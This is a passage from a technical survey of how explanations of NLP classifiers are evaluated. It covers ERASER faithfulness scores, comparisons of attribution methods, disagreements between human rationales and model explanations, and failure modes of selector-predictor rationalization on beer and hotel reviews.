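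A method that scores every token needs a cut-off to select a rationale. One option in ERASER is to select the top-scoring tokens, taking as many as annotators marked on average. The other is to remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the falls in probability, including a fall of zero for removing nothing. For example, falls of 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50 add up to 1.20, and dividing by six gives 0.20. Both scores depend on how the model handles text with missing tokens, which is unlike its training data. This dependence became a major concern in later work.

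DeYoung and colleagues used these scores to compare attention, gradients and LIME. Within each data set, all three methods explained the same classifier, unlike the systems in Lei and colleagues' comparison on beer reviews. Attention overlapped most with human marks on five of the seven data sets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. On film reviews, for example, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.417 for attention, 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. Average comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention, 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random scores. Later studies directly examined this disagreement between the two measures.

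### Five properties of nine methods

Atanasova and colleagues ran a broader comparison on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. For each task they trained an LSTM, BERT and a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words. They tested occlusion, LIME, a sampled estimate of Shapley values and three gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back. They reduced each gradient method's output to one score per token in two ways, by the mean and by the L2 norm, for nine variants in all.

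They measured agreement with people by average precision, which is high when the words people marked are near the top of a method's ranking. For faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, then 20% and so on, and took the area under the network's performance curve. A small area means that performance fell early. The table shows both measures for BERT.

| Method | Agreement: e-SNLI | Agreement: films | Agreement: tweets | Area: e-SNLI | Area: films | Area: tweets |
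|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 37 | 50 | 37 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 57 | 64 | 56 |
| LIME | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 48 | 59 | 42 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 56 | 66 | 53 |
| Occlusion | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 55 | 69 | 52 |
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 56 | 49 | 56 |

The gradient methods with the L2 norm did best on both measures for e-SNLI and tweets, but no method clearly beat random masking on film reviews. The best there, the plain gradient, had an area of 49.0 compared with 49.3 for random scores, and its results varied by about 9 points between training runs. Atanasova and colleagues suspect the reviews are hard to explain because they are long, averaging 835 tokens.

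A tweet or a pair of short sentences probably contains little evidence against its own label, so a method loses less by ignoring the sign than it does on Poerner and colleagues' stitched Yelp reviews, which mix praise and complaint. This would explain the advantage of the L2 norm over the mean, despite their seemingly contradictory result for the gradient norm.

The other three properties do not use human marks. Confidence indication measures how well one can predict the network's confidence from the difference between a text's explanation scores for the predicted class and for the other classes. Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion did best, as one would expect, since they work by observing changes in the output. Rationale consistency compares two copies of a network on the same text. If their internal activations are similar, their explanations should be too. No method did best throughout,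 though LIME did well for BERT and occlusion did best for the LSTM. Dataset consistency applies the same idea to two texts and one network. Only LIME and the gradient methods showed any correlation, and it was low to moderate.

When Atanasova and colleagues averaged the five properties, a gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of task and network, and LIME came first in two. Gradient methods also took far less computation. For BERT on e-SNLI, Shapley sampling took about 330 times as much. But agreement with people makes up a fifth of the average, so a method can improve its overall rank by giving explanations that people find plausible.

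Their check on untrained networks gives another reason to be cautious about agreement with human marks. The gradient norms of an LSTM with random weights had an average precision of 0.41 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.50 after training and 0.30 for random scores. On film reviews, the figures were 0.106 before training and 0.108 after. Some of the agreement therefore does not come from what the network learned.

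### Explanations made of pairs

All nine variants score words one at a time, so they share the limitation seen with "not good". If a man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying" down in another, neither word is a contradiction by itself. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases, the same three forms that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes. Each pair links the two parts of an input, such as a claim and its evidence.

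One study used attention, Shapley values and integrated gradients to explain the predictions of two transformers, BERT and BART, on sentence pairs and on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. It compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. To form the pairs of phrases, it scored every pair of tokens, treated the scores as links in a network, and ran an algorithm that finds tightly connected groups. Because a pair of phrases contains more words than a single token, the study matched the number of distinct tokens before comparing the three forms. It counted changes in the predicted label instead of measuring changes in probability.

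Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 combinations of data, model and technique, and pairs of tokens had the best in the other five. Pairs of phrases had the best sufficiency in seven. These results make sense because phrases keep the context a model needs but also include words that do not affect the prediction. In nine combinations, pairs of phrases also helped a second network imitate the first one's predictions more than any other form of explanation did, improving its F1 by up to 7.9 points.

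Sun and colleagues report that pairs of phrases agree better with human annotations than single tokens do, but chance accounts for most of that agreement. For BERT on sentence pairs, phrases chosen by attention had an average precision of 78.3%, against 77.0% for random phrases. Single tokens chosen by integrated gradients scored 70.7%, below the 76.3% for random tokens. Attention did much better than chance only at linking the right phrases, scoring 57.4% against 33.8%. Links chosen by Shapley values scored 30.2%, below chance.

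### Putting human marks through the same tests

A human rationale is also a subset of the text, so one can compute its comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, did this for six data sets, four of them from ERASER, and four kinds of classifier. They defined sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in probability, so a higher value means a more sufficient rationale. The most accurate classifier was RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. On five of the six data sets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler models such as logistic regression.

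Individual examples show that a human rationale can score poorly because of either the annotator or the model. In one FEVER example, the annotator left out the title of the album that the claim was about, and sufficiency was 0.005. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, and removing that one lowered the probability of "attack" by 0.001. In the example with "sits" and "laying", the annotator marked exactly the right words, but sufficiency was still 0.002 because the model had not learned that they conflict.

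Some labels have no evidence to mark. If a comment contains no personal attack, the correct rationale is empty, and an empty rationale can get an excellent score. Suppose a classifier gives a polite comment a 0.95 probability of "no attack" and gives an empty text 0.93. The sufficiency of the empty rationale is then 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling:

normalised sufficiency = (*S*(rationale) − *S*(empty)) / (1 − *S*(empty))

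The empty rationale now gets 0, and a rationale that preserves the full prediction gets 1.

### Who marks the text, and on what instructions

Most projects tell annotators the label and ask them to justify it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) let annotators choose the label themselves and mark the words that supported it, then compared the marks only where the labels matched. The 744 annotators came from six groups, combining two age ranges with three ethnic categories, and their marks differed systematically between groups. Explanations of 16 transformers, computed from attention and relevance propagation, tended to agree best with the marks of older and white annotators. Explanations of larger models agreed less with people's marks than those of smaller models did. Each group supplied only one annotator per text, so the results show average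 differences and reveal little about any single text.

Researchers can partly control careless work and vague instructions, though differences between groups are hard to avoid. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) varied the approval rate required of workers and the instructions they received on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, using 100 film-review sentences and 100 questions from CoS-E. About 17% of the CoS-E submissions from workers with approval rates above 80% had no marks at all, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject them. This fell to about 1.7% among workers with rates above 95%. Even highly rated workers sometimes marked only the first word or random words like "the" and "is".

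Chiang and Lee then selected reliable workers by hand and gave them seven versions of the instructions. For film-review sentences, the table shows four of these versions, the share of words marked under each, and the agreement between the marks and three explanation methods for BERT. Agreement is the highest κ with any of three annotators, averaged over the sentences. The smoothed gradient averages the gradient norm over several slightly altered copies of the input.

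| Instruction | Words marked | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the sentiment | 36% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Mark parts that support the sentiment | 32% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| The same, with long phrases as examples | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

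Integrated gradients ranked first under two of the seven instructions and third under the other five, although the classifier and token scores stayed the same. Part of the shift may come from explanation length, since Chiang and Lee kept as many top-scoring words as the annotators had marked. Annotators agreed most under the instruction about removal. That instruction describes almost exactly what occlusion computes, but occlusion reached a κ of only 0.34 under it. The patterns were weaker on CoS-E, where BERT answered 48.5% of the questions correctly and may have done little sensible reasoning for the explanations to reveal.

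Published data sets often omit the annotators' qualifications or the instructions they were given. According to Chiang and Lee, three of ERASER's seven data sets came with information about qualifications and the other four with detailed instructions, but none came with both.

### What disagreement with people can establish

The best argument for comparing explanations with the words people marked is that this can reveal a fault that deletion tests cannot. When a classifier predicts a beer's smell rating from remarks about its colour, deleting those remarks changes the prediction. An explanation that marks them therefore scores well on comprehensiveness, but the score does not reveal that the classifier is relying on the wrong text. The human marks also show whether an explanation is usable, since a reader who cannot see why the highlighted words would support a rating cannot check or contest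 it.

Another argument is that gradients and deletions are computed without the human marks, so any agreement with those marks must have another source. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* concedes that the similarity may well reflect the model's own reasoning, but rejects human marks as a measure of faithfulness. The result for untrained LSTMs weakens the inference but doesn't rule it out, because agreement on e-SNLI rose with training.

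*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) objects that a model can be right without reasoning as people do. On RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, a model kept its answer in a large share of cases after the question was removed from the input. People need the question and would mark it as evidence, so a faithful explanation of this model, which might leave the question out, would lose points if it did.

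The film reviews offer a more ordinary example than RACE, where the model may have exploited a flawed test. Zaidan and colleagues trained one classifier on reviews with the rationales removed and another on the rationales alone. The first was more accurate, although the comparison somewhat favours it because the test reviews were complete and resembled its training texts more closely. Even so, the text that the annotator had not marked contained plenty of evidence about whether a review was positive. It is legitimate for a classifier to use this evidence, and an explanation that reports it accurately will disagree with the annotator.

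Low agreement with a human rationale can mean that the explanation is wrong, that the model relies on the wrong text, or that the annotator left out good evidence. Asking annotators to mark all the evidence makes omissions less likely, and separate tests of whether the explanation is faithful to the model can rule out a wrong explanation. The remaining doubt is smallest when the explanation highlights text about a different subject. Annotators asked about a beer's smell may choose different words from a sentence describing it, but no reasonable instructions would lead them to mark its colour.

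## Correlated aspects and selectors that pick the wrong text, 2019 to 2026

A selector-predictor model trained on ordinary beer reviews may explain a beer's smell rating by marking remarks about its colour, because the ratings for different aspects mostly rise and fall together. Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by training on a decorrelated subset, about 5% of the reviews. Later researchers wanted models that could also learn from the other 95%.

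A small example shows why correlation between aspects makes a selector pick the wrong text. Suppose every review has a positive or negative label for appearance and another for smell, both values are equally common, and the two labels agree in 85% of reviews. Reviewers write bluntly about smell and more vaguely about appearance, so the smell text always indicates the correct smell label, but the appearance text indicates the correct appearance label only 80% of the time. The selector can pass only one of the two passages to a predictor of the appearance label. The predictor will be right 80% of the time with the appearance text and 85% of the time with the smell text.

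The same comparison can be made in bits, where one bit settles an even yes-or-no question. A passage that gives the right answer with probability *p* carries

*I* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits about the label. That is 0.28 bits for the appearance text and 0.39 bits for the smell text. A selector trained to make the prediction as accurate as possible will therefore pick the smell text to explain the appearance label.

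This explanation is faithful because the predictor saw only the smell text. The fault is in the model, and testing its accuracy on similar reviews will not expose it. The smell text has the advantage only while the smell and appearance labels agree more than 80% of the time. If they agreed in 60% of reviews, the smell text would carry just 0.03 bits about appearance, which is why training on decorrelated reviews helps.

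### Comparing groups of reviews

In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to train on reviews with correlated aspects. They reasoned that the text that really accounts for a rating should predict it equally well in every group of reviews, or "environment", while the predictive value of other text should vary with the strength of the correlation. Different brands of beer could serve as environments, for example, because some brands look better than they taste.

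In their numerical example, three features each predict a smell label correctly 90% of the time. The text about smell causes the label, the reviewer's overall verdict is an effect of the label, and the text about palate is only correlated with the other two features. Accuracy therefore gives a selector no basis for choosing among them. In a second environment, the smell text is positive 60% of the time instead of 50%. It still predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, but the accuracy of the other two features now depends on their value. The overall verdict is right 92.6% of the time when positive and 86.7% when negative, and the palate text is right 91.2% of the time when positive and 88.3% when negative.

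To exploit such differences, Chang and colleagues train one selector with two predictors. Both predictors see only the rationale, but one also learns which environment the review came from. In its simplest form, the selector's cost is

cost = *L*₁ + λ(*L*₁ − *L*₂)

where *L*₁ is the loss of the ordinary predictor and *L*₂ the loss of the informed one. If knowing the environment improves the prediction, the second term penalises the rationale.

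Suppose the appearance and smell labels agree in 85% of reviews in one environment and 95% in another of equal size. With the smell text, the ordinary predictor has a loss of 0.469 bits and the informed one 0.448, because the informed one can adjust its confidence to the environment. The gap is 0.021 bits. With the appearance text, both have a loss of 0.722 bits, so there is no gap. Since the ordinary loss is much lower with the smell text, λ must be above about 12 before the selector switches to the appearance text. The method therefore depends on environments that differ enough and a penalty that is high enough.

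For the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues used nearly the same regression as Lei and colleagues but kept the reviews with the smallest errors, where the ratings are most strongly correlated. They took 5,000 reviews from the quarter with the lowest errors for one environment and 5,000 from the next quarter for the other. Each selector had to pick one unbroken stretch of text. The table gives F1 against the sentence labels for stretches of 20 words.

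| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' type | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| With a complement predictor | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| Invariant rationalization | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

The second model adds a predictor for the unselected words to address a different failure, described below. It had the highest accuracy of the three on the appearance label, 82.6%, although its rationales were nearly all about something else. The first model's precision for appearance was 13.5%. Sentences about appearance make up about 18.5% of an average review, so picking words at random would have been more precise.

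Chang and colleagues also added punctuation marks to film reviews so that the marks matched the label more often in one environment than in the other. The older type of selector picked the marks in 78% of test reviews, while the invariant selector never picked them.

The method's main drawback is that it needs extra information. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* that researchers must know in advance which correlations to break, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that environments can almost never expose every misleading feature. In the beer experiment, this knowledge came from the ratings of the other aspects. The regression error also depends on the target rating, so a remark about appearance may not predict the appearance rating equally well in both groups.

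### Asking what the rest of the text would add

The criterion that Liu and colleagues (2023) propose needs no environments. It requires that, once the rationale is known, the rest of the review should tell nothing more about the label. If *X* is the review, *Z* the rationale and *Y* the label, this means

*P*(*Y* | *Z*) = *P*(*Y* | *X*)

The predictor is trained on both full reviews and rationales. The selector is trained to bring the predictions from the two closer together by reducing their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

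The argument for this criterion is causal. In their example, a good brand tends to produce beers that both smell and taste good, and the smell label depends only on the text about smell. If each of these links holds 90% of the time, the text about taste predicts the smell label correctly 75.6% of the time. But once the text about smell is known, the text about taste adds no information about the label. The smell text then separates the label from everything else in the review, a relation called d-separation.

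This argument assumes that the label does not influence the text. In their example, Chang and colleagues instead assume that the label, a smell rating, affects the overall verdict in the text. If they are right, the verdict still helps predict the rating after one has read the text about smell. On BeerAdvocate, the same person wrote the review and gave the ratings, so both may reflect what that person thought of the beer.

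The criterion also fails in the example of the vague appearance text. The two passages together carry 0.54 bits about the appearance label. Selecting the appearance text leaves 0.26 bits in the rest of the review, while selecting the smell text leaves only 0.15, so the criterion favours the smell text too. This follows from an identity in information theory:

*I*(*Y*; rest | *Z*) = *I*(*Y*; *X*) − *I*(*Y*; *Z*)

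The full review contains the same information about the label, *I*(*Y*; *X*), whichever rationale the selector picks. Minimising the information left in the rest of the review is therefore the same as maximising the information in the rationale. With perfect predictors and rationales of equal length, the new criterion would choose the same text as the old one. Any advantage must come from training, which also gives the predictor full reviews, so it learns to use passages that the selector has not yet picked.

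That advantage was large. The table shows F1 on the correlated beer reviews when each model selects about 20% of the text. FR is the 2022 model in which the selector and predictor share an encoder, the network that reads the text. A perfect score is impossible at this length because the annotators marked less than 20% of the text for every aspect, so the last row gives an estimate of the highest possible score.

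| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' type | 42.0 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Invariant rationalization | 62.8 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| FR | 79.6 | 65.2 | 45.3 |
| Conditional dependence | 82.3 | 72.8 | 50.5 |
| Highest possible | 96 | 88 | 77 |

FR has no special protection against correlated aspects, yet it did better than invariant rationalization on all three aspects. The correlation also lowered its scores only slightly. In later tests on decorrelated reviews, FR scored 80.2 for appearance and 51.7 for palate, which is 1 and 6 points more than on the correlated reviews. The older type of model scored 72.1 and 58.8, a gain of about 30 points on each. These differences are rough because the figures come from different implementations. They still suggest that the wrong text in the correlated reviews was often not the most informative, and that the older models failed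 to find the more informative text.

### Learning all the aspects together

Another approach is to use each passage for only one aspect. If a model in the earlier example must predict both labels under this constraint, matching each passage to its own label yields 1.00 bit about smell and 0.28 about appearance, or 1.28 in total. Swapping the passages yields 0.39 bits about appearance and 0.13 about smell, or 0.52 in total. The smell text is still the better predictor of appearance, but using it for that leaves only the appearance text to predict smell.

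*Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2021) presents the Multi-Target Masker, a model in which aspects compete for each word. The model divides a probability of 1 among the aspects and an "irrelevant" category, so a word with a probability of 0.9 for smell has at most 0.1 left for appearance. Two penalties control how much text the model selects and how often neighbouring words switch aspects.

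They trained it on the full beer collection, where the average correlation between the four aspect ratings was 71.8%. Its precision was 96.7% for appearance, 96.6% for smell and 81.7% for palate, slightly higher than Lei and colleagues' selector had achieved on decorrelated reviews with the same amount of text. Learning the aspects together did not produce this precision by itself. An attention model that also predicted all four ratings, but weighted the text separately for each aspect without competition between aspects, reached only 44.9%, 51.3% and 32.9%. That model also lacked the two penalties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition.

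Selector-predictor models are attractive because words outside the rationale cannot affect the prediction, but the masker only partly guarantees this. It multiplies each word's embedding by the word's probability for the aspect, but the rationale contains only the words for which that aspect is the most probable. A word with a probability of 0.3 for smell can therefore influence the smell prediction without appearing in its rationale.

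In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) trained their model, ConRAT, using only overall ratings, not aspect ratings. ConRAT picks several stretches of text, called concepts, identifies which are relevant to the review, and adds up their contributions to the prediction. Penalties discourage the concepts from overlapping or having similar content. For the beer reviews, ConRAT learned ten concepts and kept the five that overlapped least, which the researchers matched to the five aspects by hand.

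When selecting stretches of 20 words, ConRAT had an average F1 of 44.9, compared with 34.8 for invariant rationalization, which needed a separate model for each aspect.

| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate | Taste | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant rationalization | 49.6 | 26.9 | 24.1 | 34.5 | 39.2 |
| ConRAT | 55.3 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 42.4 | 60.7 |

Starting with 20 concepts instead of ten lowered the average considerably, to 32.8. In a smaller version with five concepts of ten words each, removing the penalty on overlap raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1% but lowered the rationales' F1 from 26.9 to 18.4. ConRAT never predicts the smell rating, so its smell concept cannot explain one. The concept instead shows what the review's remarks about smell contributed to the overall rating.

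In *MARE*, Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2024) returned to separate aspect ratings and built their model on BERT. They put one special token per aspect in front of the review, and each token gathers information from the words selected for its aspect. The model blocks the exchange of information between words selected for different aspects. Unlike the Multi-Target Masker, MARE can assign a word to more than one aspect. It trains on one aspect at a time, so it can also learn from hotel reviews labeled for only one aspect.

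On correlated beer reviews with 20% of the text selected, MARE's F1 was 86.6 for appearance, 83.2 for smell and 61.5 for palate, higher than any score in the earlier table. But most of that table's models are small recurrent networks. YOFO is a fairer comparison because it is also a BERT model and deletes words in a similar way, but it learns each aspect separately. It scored 82.2, 85.2 and 56.0. Learning the aspects jointly therefore seems to have helped with appearance and palate but not with smell, and most of MARE's lead over the older models probably has other causes.

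MARE's rationales are also weaker evidence of what the model used than their scores suggest. The model keeps every word through the early layers of BERT and starts deleting words at the ninth, by which point each word has already taken in information from its neighbours through attention. A kept word about appearance could therefore carry information from a deleted sentence about smell, just as the attended word "was" could carry information from "waste" in Jain and Wallace's film review.

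### Rationales that work as a code

Selectors can also fail when the aspects are not correlated. In degeneration, the selector learns to signal the label to the predictor through meaningless tokens. Liu and colleagues (2023) reprint a beer review with a negative label for smell, from which the selector picked a hyphen. The reviewer had used hyphens to mark the different parts of the review. If the selector includes a hyphen for negative reviews and omits hyphens for positive ones, the predictor can predict the label from whether a hyphen is present, without using any information about the beer.

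Jacovi and Goldberg describe a selector that signals the label through the positions of the text it selects, which is a code of the same kind. Degeneration differs from the problem of correlated aspects, where the wrong text does contain evidence about the label. A hyphen is uninformative to a reader, and it helps the predictor only because the selector picks it more often for one label than for another.

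In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu and colleagues added a complement predictor, which is trained to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector is trained to help the main predictor and hinder this one. If it selects only a hyphen, all the real evidence stays in the rest of the review, so the complement predictor succeeds and the selector is penalized.

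This remedy can make the problem of correlated aspects worse. When the selector has correctly picked the appearance text, the smell text in the remainder still predicts the appearance label, so training pushes the selector to pick the smell text too. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with 30-word stretches, the model's F1 for appearance was 14.0 with the complement predictor and 29.3 without it. They left the complement predictor out of the experiment with added punctuation, because the selector would have had to select the added marks to keep them out of the remainder.

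The shared encoder in FR is also less able to specialise in a code, because it must process full reviews for the selector as well as rationales for the predictor. In the older models, the predictor has its own encoder, which sees only rationales and can adapt completely to hyphens.

FR's developers tested this resistance on decorrelated reviews with the palate label by starting the selector in a state that already encouraged a code, at three levels of severity. Liu and colleagues (2023) later ran the same test on their conditional-dependence model.

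| Model | F1, mild | F1, medium | F1, severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' type | 42.7 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| FR | 63.4 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
| Conditional dependence | 62.6 | 61.4 | 63.1 |

As the first model's rationale F1 fell from 42.7 to 8.8, its accuracy rose from 83.9% to 87.6%, so choosing between these models by accuracy would have meant picking the one with the worst rationales.

### Two parts that keep each other from improving

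A selector can also get stuck on text that contains real but inferior evidence. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this interlocking. Suppose a review has two sentences, the first more informative than the second, and the selector happens to pick the second initially. The predictor learns to use that sentence and is not trained on the first. If the selector then switches to the first sentence, the predictor predicts poorly from it, so the selector returns to the second.

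The paper gives example losses for the four combinations:

| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1. But from the bottom right corner, a change by the selector alone raises the loss from 2 to 10, and a change by the predictor alone raises it to 20. Gradual change doesn't help either. If the selector picks the first sentence with probability π, the better of the two predictors has a loss of

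min(20 − 19π, 2 + 8π)

The loss starts at 2 when π = 0, climbs to about 7.3 when π = 2/3, and then falls to 1. Training that follows the slope downhill from π = 0 will stay at 2. The paper proves that the loss is generally concave, as it is here, when the predictor adapts fully to the selector.

Its remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities. This predictor can learn that a sentence is useful even when the selector gives it a low probability. The selector is trained to help both predictors and to keep their outputs close. After training, A2R discards the second predictor, so the final prediction depends on the selected text alone. The loss for weighted reading has a better shape for training under certain assumptions, but its lowest point may give weight to both sentences, so A2R has to balance the two losses. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect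 Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that this balance is one more setting to tune, that A2R handles only one aspect at a time, and that it isn't guaranteed to prevent interlocking.

The scores that Jiang and colleagues collected for decorrelated beer reviews and for hotel reviews show only modest benefits. All the models in the table selected about as much text as the annotators marked.

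| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' type | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| A2R | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |

A2R improved scores on smell, service and cleanliness but did worse on palate and location. FR improved scores on all six aspects. FR's encoder processes full reviews, which may help against both interlocking and codes, so its scores do not show which of the two failures had limited the older model.

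### High accuracy from random words

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that a selector can create a misleading correlation even when the data contain none. For example, full stops appear in both positive and negative reviews. But if the selector passes on a full stop from 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, then 90% of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, which rewards the selector for continuing to select full stops in this way.

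Their main demonstration uses decorrelated reviews labeled for smell. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review, but the training did not reward it for helping the prediction. They then trained a predictor on these more or less random words, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to a predictor trained on full text. When they gave the same selections to the full-text predictor, its accuracy was about 58%. They conclude that the selections contained little real sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned meaningless patterns.

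Much of the 95% is probably overfitting, meaning that the predictor memorised its training examples. The roughly 30,000 training reviews averaged 144 tokens, so each selection had about 14 tokens, enough to make most of them unique. Training did not reward the selector for helping the prediction, so it gave no signal to treat positive and negative reviews differently. If the selector had created a correlation anyway, the correlation should also have appeared in new reviews, because the same selector would have processed them. Liu and colleagues report that the predictor did not generalise well to the validation reviews, and they mention overfitting to simple patterns.

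The 58% is also hard to interpret. The full-text predictor was never trained on reviews with nine-tenths of their words missing, so it may have failed to detect some of the sentiment that remained. A better measure would be how accurately the predictor trained on fragments classifies new reviews, compared with always guessing the more common label. Always guessing "positive" would be right for about 75% of the validation reviews.

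The experiment does show a risk in training. If a predictor can reach 95% training accuracy on random words, finding the real evidence can raise that accuracy by at most five points. Training then gives the selector little reward for finding the evidence, whether the predictor has learned a code or memorised the reviews.

To discourage such patterns, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a second selector, called an attacker, that searches each review for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick one from a negative review and get a positive prediction. The predictor then trains on the attacker's selections with a target of 50% for each label, so that it learns to treat them as uninformative.

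Reviews often contain both praise and complaint, so the attacker may also find real evidence. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens then. Suppose a phrase occurs in a share *P*₁ of positive reviews and *P*₂ of negative ones, the selector picks it whenever it occurs in a positive review, and the attacker does the same in negative reviews. The predictor will settle on a probability of

1 − *P*₂ / (2*P*₁ + 2*P*₂)

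that the phrase is positive. For a phrase that occurs in 60% of positive and 20% of negative reviews, this is 0.875, so the predictor can still use it.

The same formula applies to codes. A full stop occurs in practically every review, so *P*₁ = *P*₂ and the probability is 0.75. The predictor therefore still uses the full stop when the attacker is present, but the loss for each positive review is 0.42 bits, compared with 0.19 for the phrase, which is real evidence. Without the attacker, both losses could approach zero, and training would not favour the phrase over the full stop.

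The attacker succeeded very often against the older type of model, but only about half the time against a predictor trained to resist it. The attacker could have succeeded by finding a complaint about taste in a review with a positive smell label, so its high success rate does not prove that the older predictor relied on meaningless patterns. Liu and colleagues consider such cases useful because they teach the predictor to ignore remarks about other aspects.

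The table shows F1 with and without the attacker. The models selected about 20% of the text in the decorrelated beer reviews and about 10% in the hotel reviews.

| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate | Location | Service | Cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' type | 72.1 | 49.8 | 58.8 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| The same with attacker | 76.2 | 54.5 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
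| FR | 80.2 | 69.4 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| FR with attacker | 82.7 | 71.2 | 53.7 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |

Including the beer tests at 10% and 30%, the attacker raised F1 in all 24 comparisons, by 0.2 to 13.6 points. All the text experiments used a single random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and other random parts of training. Luck is unlikely to explain all 24 gains, but a different seed could easily change a gain of one or two points. For comparison, MARE's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.3 points across three seeds.

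Almost all the annotated reviews in the beer test are positive, which also weakens most of the results in this line of work. There are 923 positive and 13 negative reviews for appearance, 848 and 29 for smell, and 785 and 20 for palate. A selector could pick the right sentences from positive reviews and only a hyphen from every negative one, and its F1 would barely drop. The hotel test sets are almost evenly balanced, so they are a better check for this behavior.

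Replacing the small recurrent networks with BERT made the rationales much worse. With 10% of the text selected, the score for FR with the attacker fell from 57.7 to 33.6 for appearance, from 66.9 to 40.5 for smell and from 62.6 to 33.3 for palate. Part of the drop may have occurred because the BERT models, unlike the recurrent ones, had no penalty for scattered selections. But FR's developers had already found even larger drops for appearance, cited by Liu and colleagues (2023), from 72.3 to 14.7 for the older type of model and from 82.8 to 29.8 for FR. Random selection would score about 18 in that test.

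BERT cannot be the only obstacle, since the conditional-dependence model improved from 80.1 to 87.1 with it, and MARE reached 92.5 on the same aspect. A more powerful predictor may be better at learning codes and memorising fragments, which would do the most harm when nothing in the training discourages it. Liu and colleagues (2023) call the cause unresolved. They found that results with pretrained models such as BERT were very sensitive to the training settings, and advised researchers to test new selection methods on small networks until someone explains why.

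## Planting the evidence in the training data, 2020 to 2022

Human labels can show that a selector has picked text about the wrong aspect, but not which text an ordinary classifier used, because several parts of a review may predict the same rating. Experimenters can remove most of this uncertainty by building the data themselves so that only certain words reveal the label.

### A task that defines its own evidence

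In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) tried to derive the evidence from the definition of a task. Their models read a question and a passage and decide whether the passage contains the answer. If it does, the reference evidence is the sentence with the answer, whose location is recorded in existing question-answering data sets. Rychener and colleagues chose whole sentences because a model may not need the answer itself. It can use the words "capital of France is" to tell that a passage gives the capital of France, without reading "Paris".

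They checked this reference by deleting text. For a question-answering model based on the transformer ALBERT, removing the answer sentence lowered the average probability of "answerable" from 0.94 to 0.24, while removing everything else lowered it only to 0.90. The second model, a RoBERTa classifier, gave probabilities that were nearly always 0 or 1, and removing the answer sentence lowered its average by 0.62, so it still judged the question answerable in about 38% of passages. Other text in those passages was enough for that prediction, and a faithful explanation might well mark that text.

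The table shows how often each method gave its highest score to the answer sentence. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. The passages averaged about five sentences.

| Method | RoBERTa classifier | ALBERT model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 74.7% | 91.1% |
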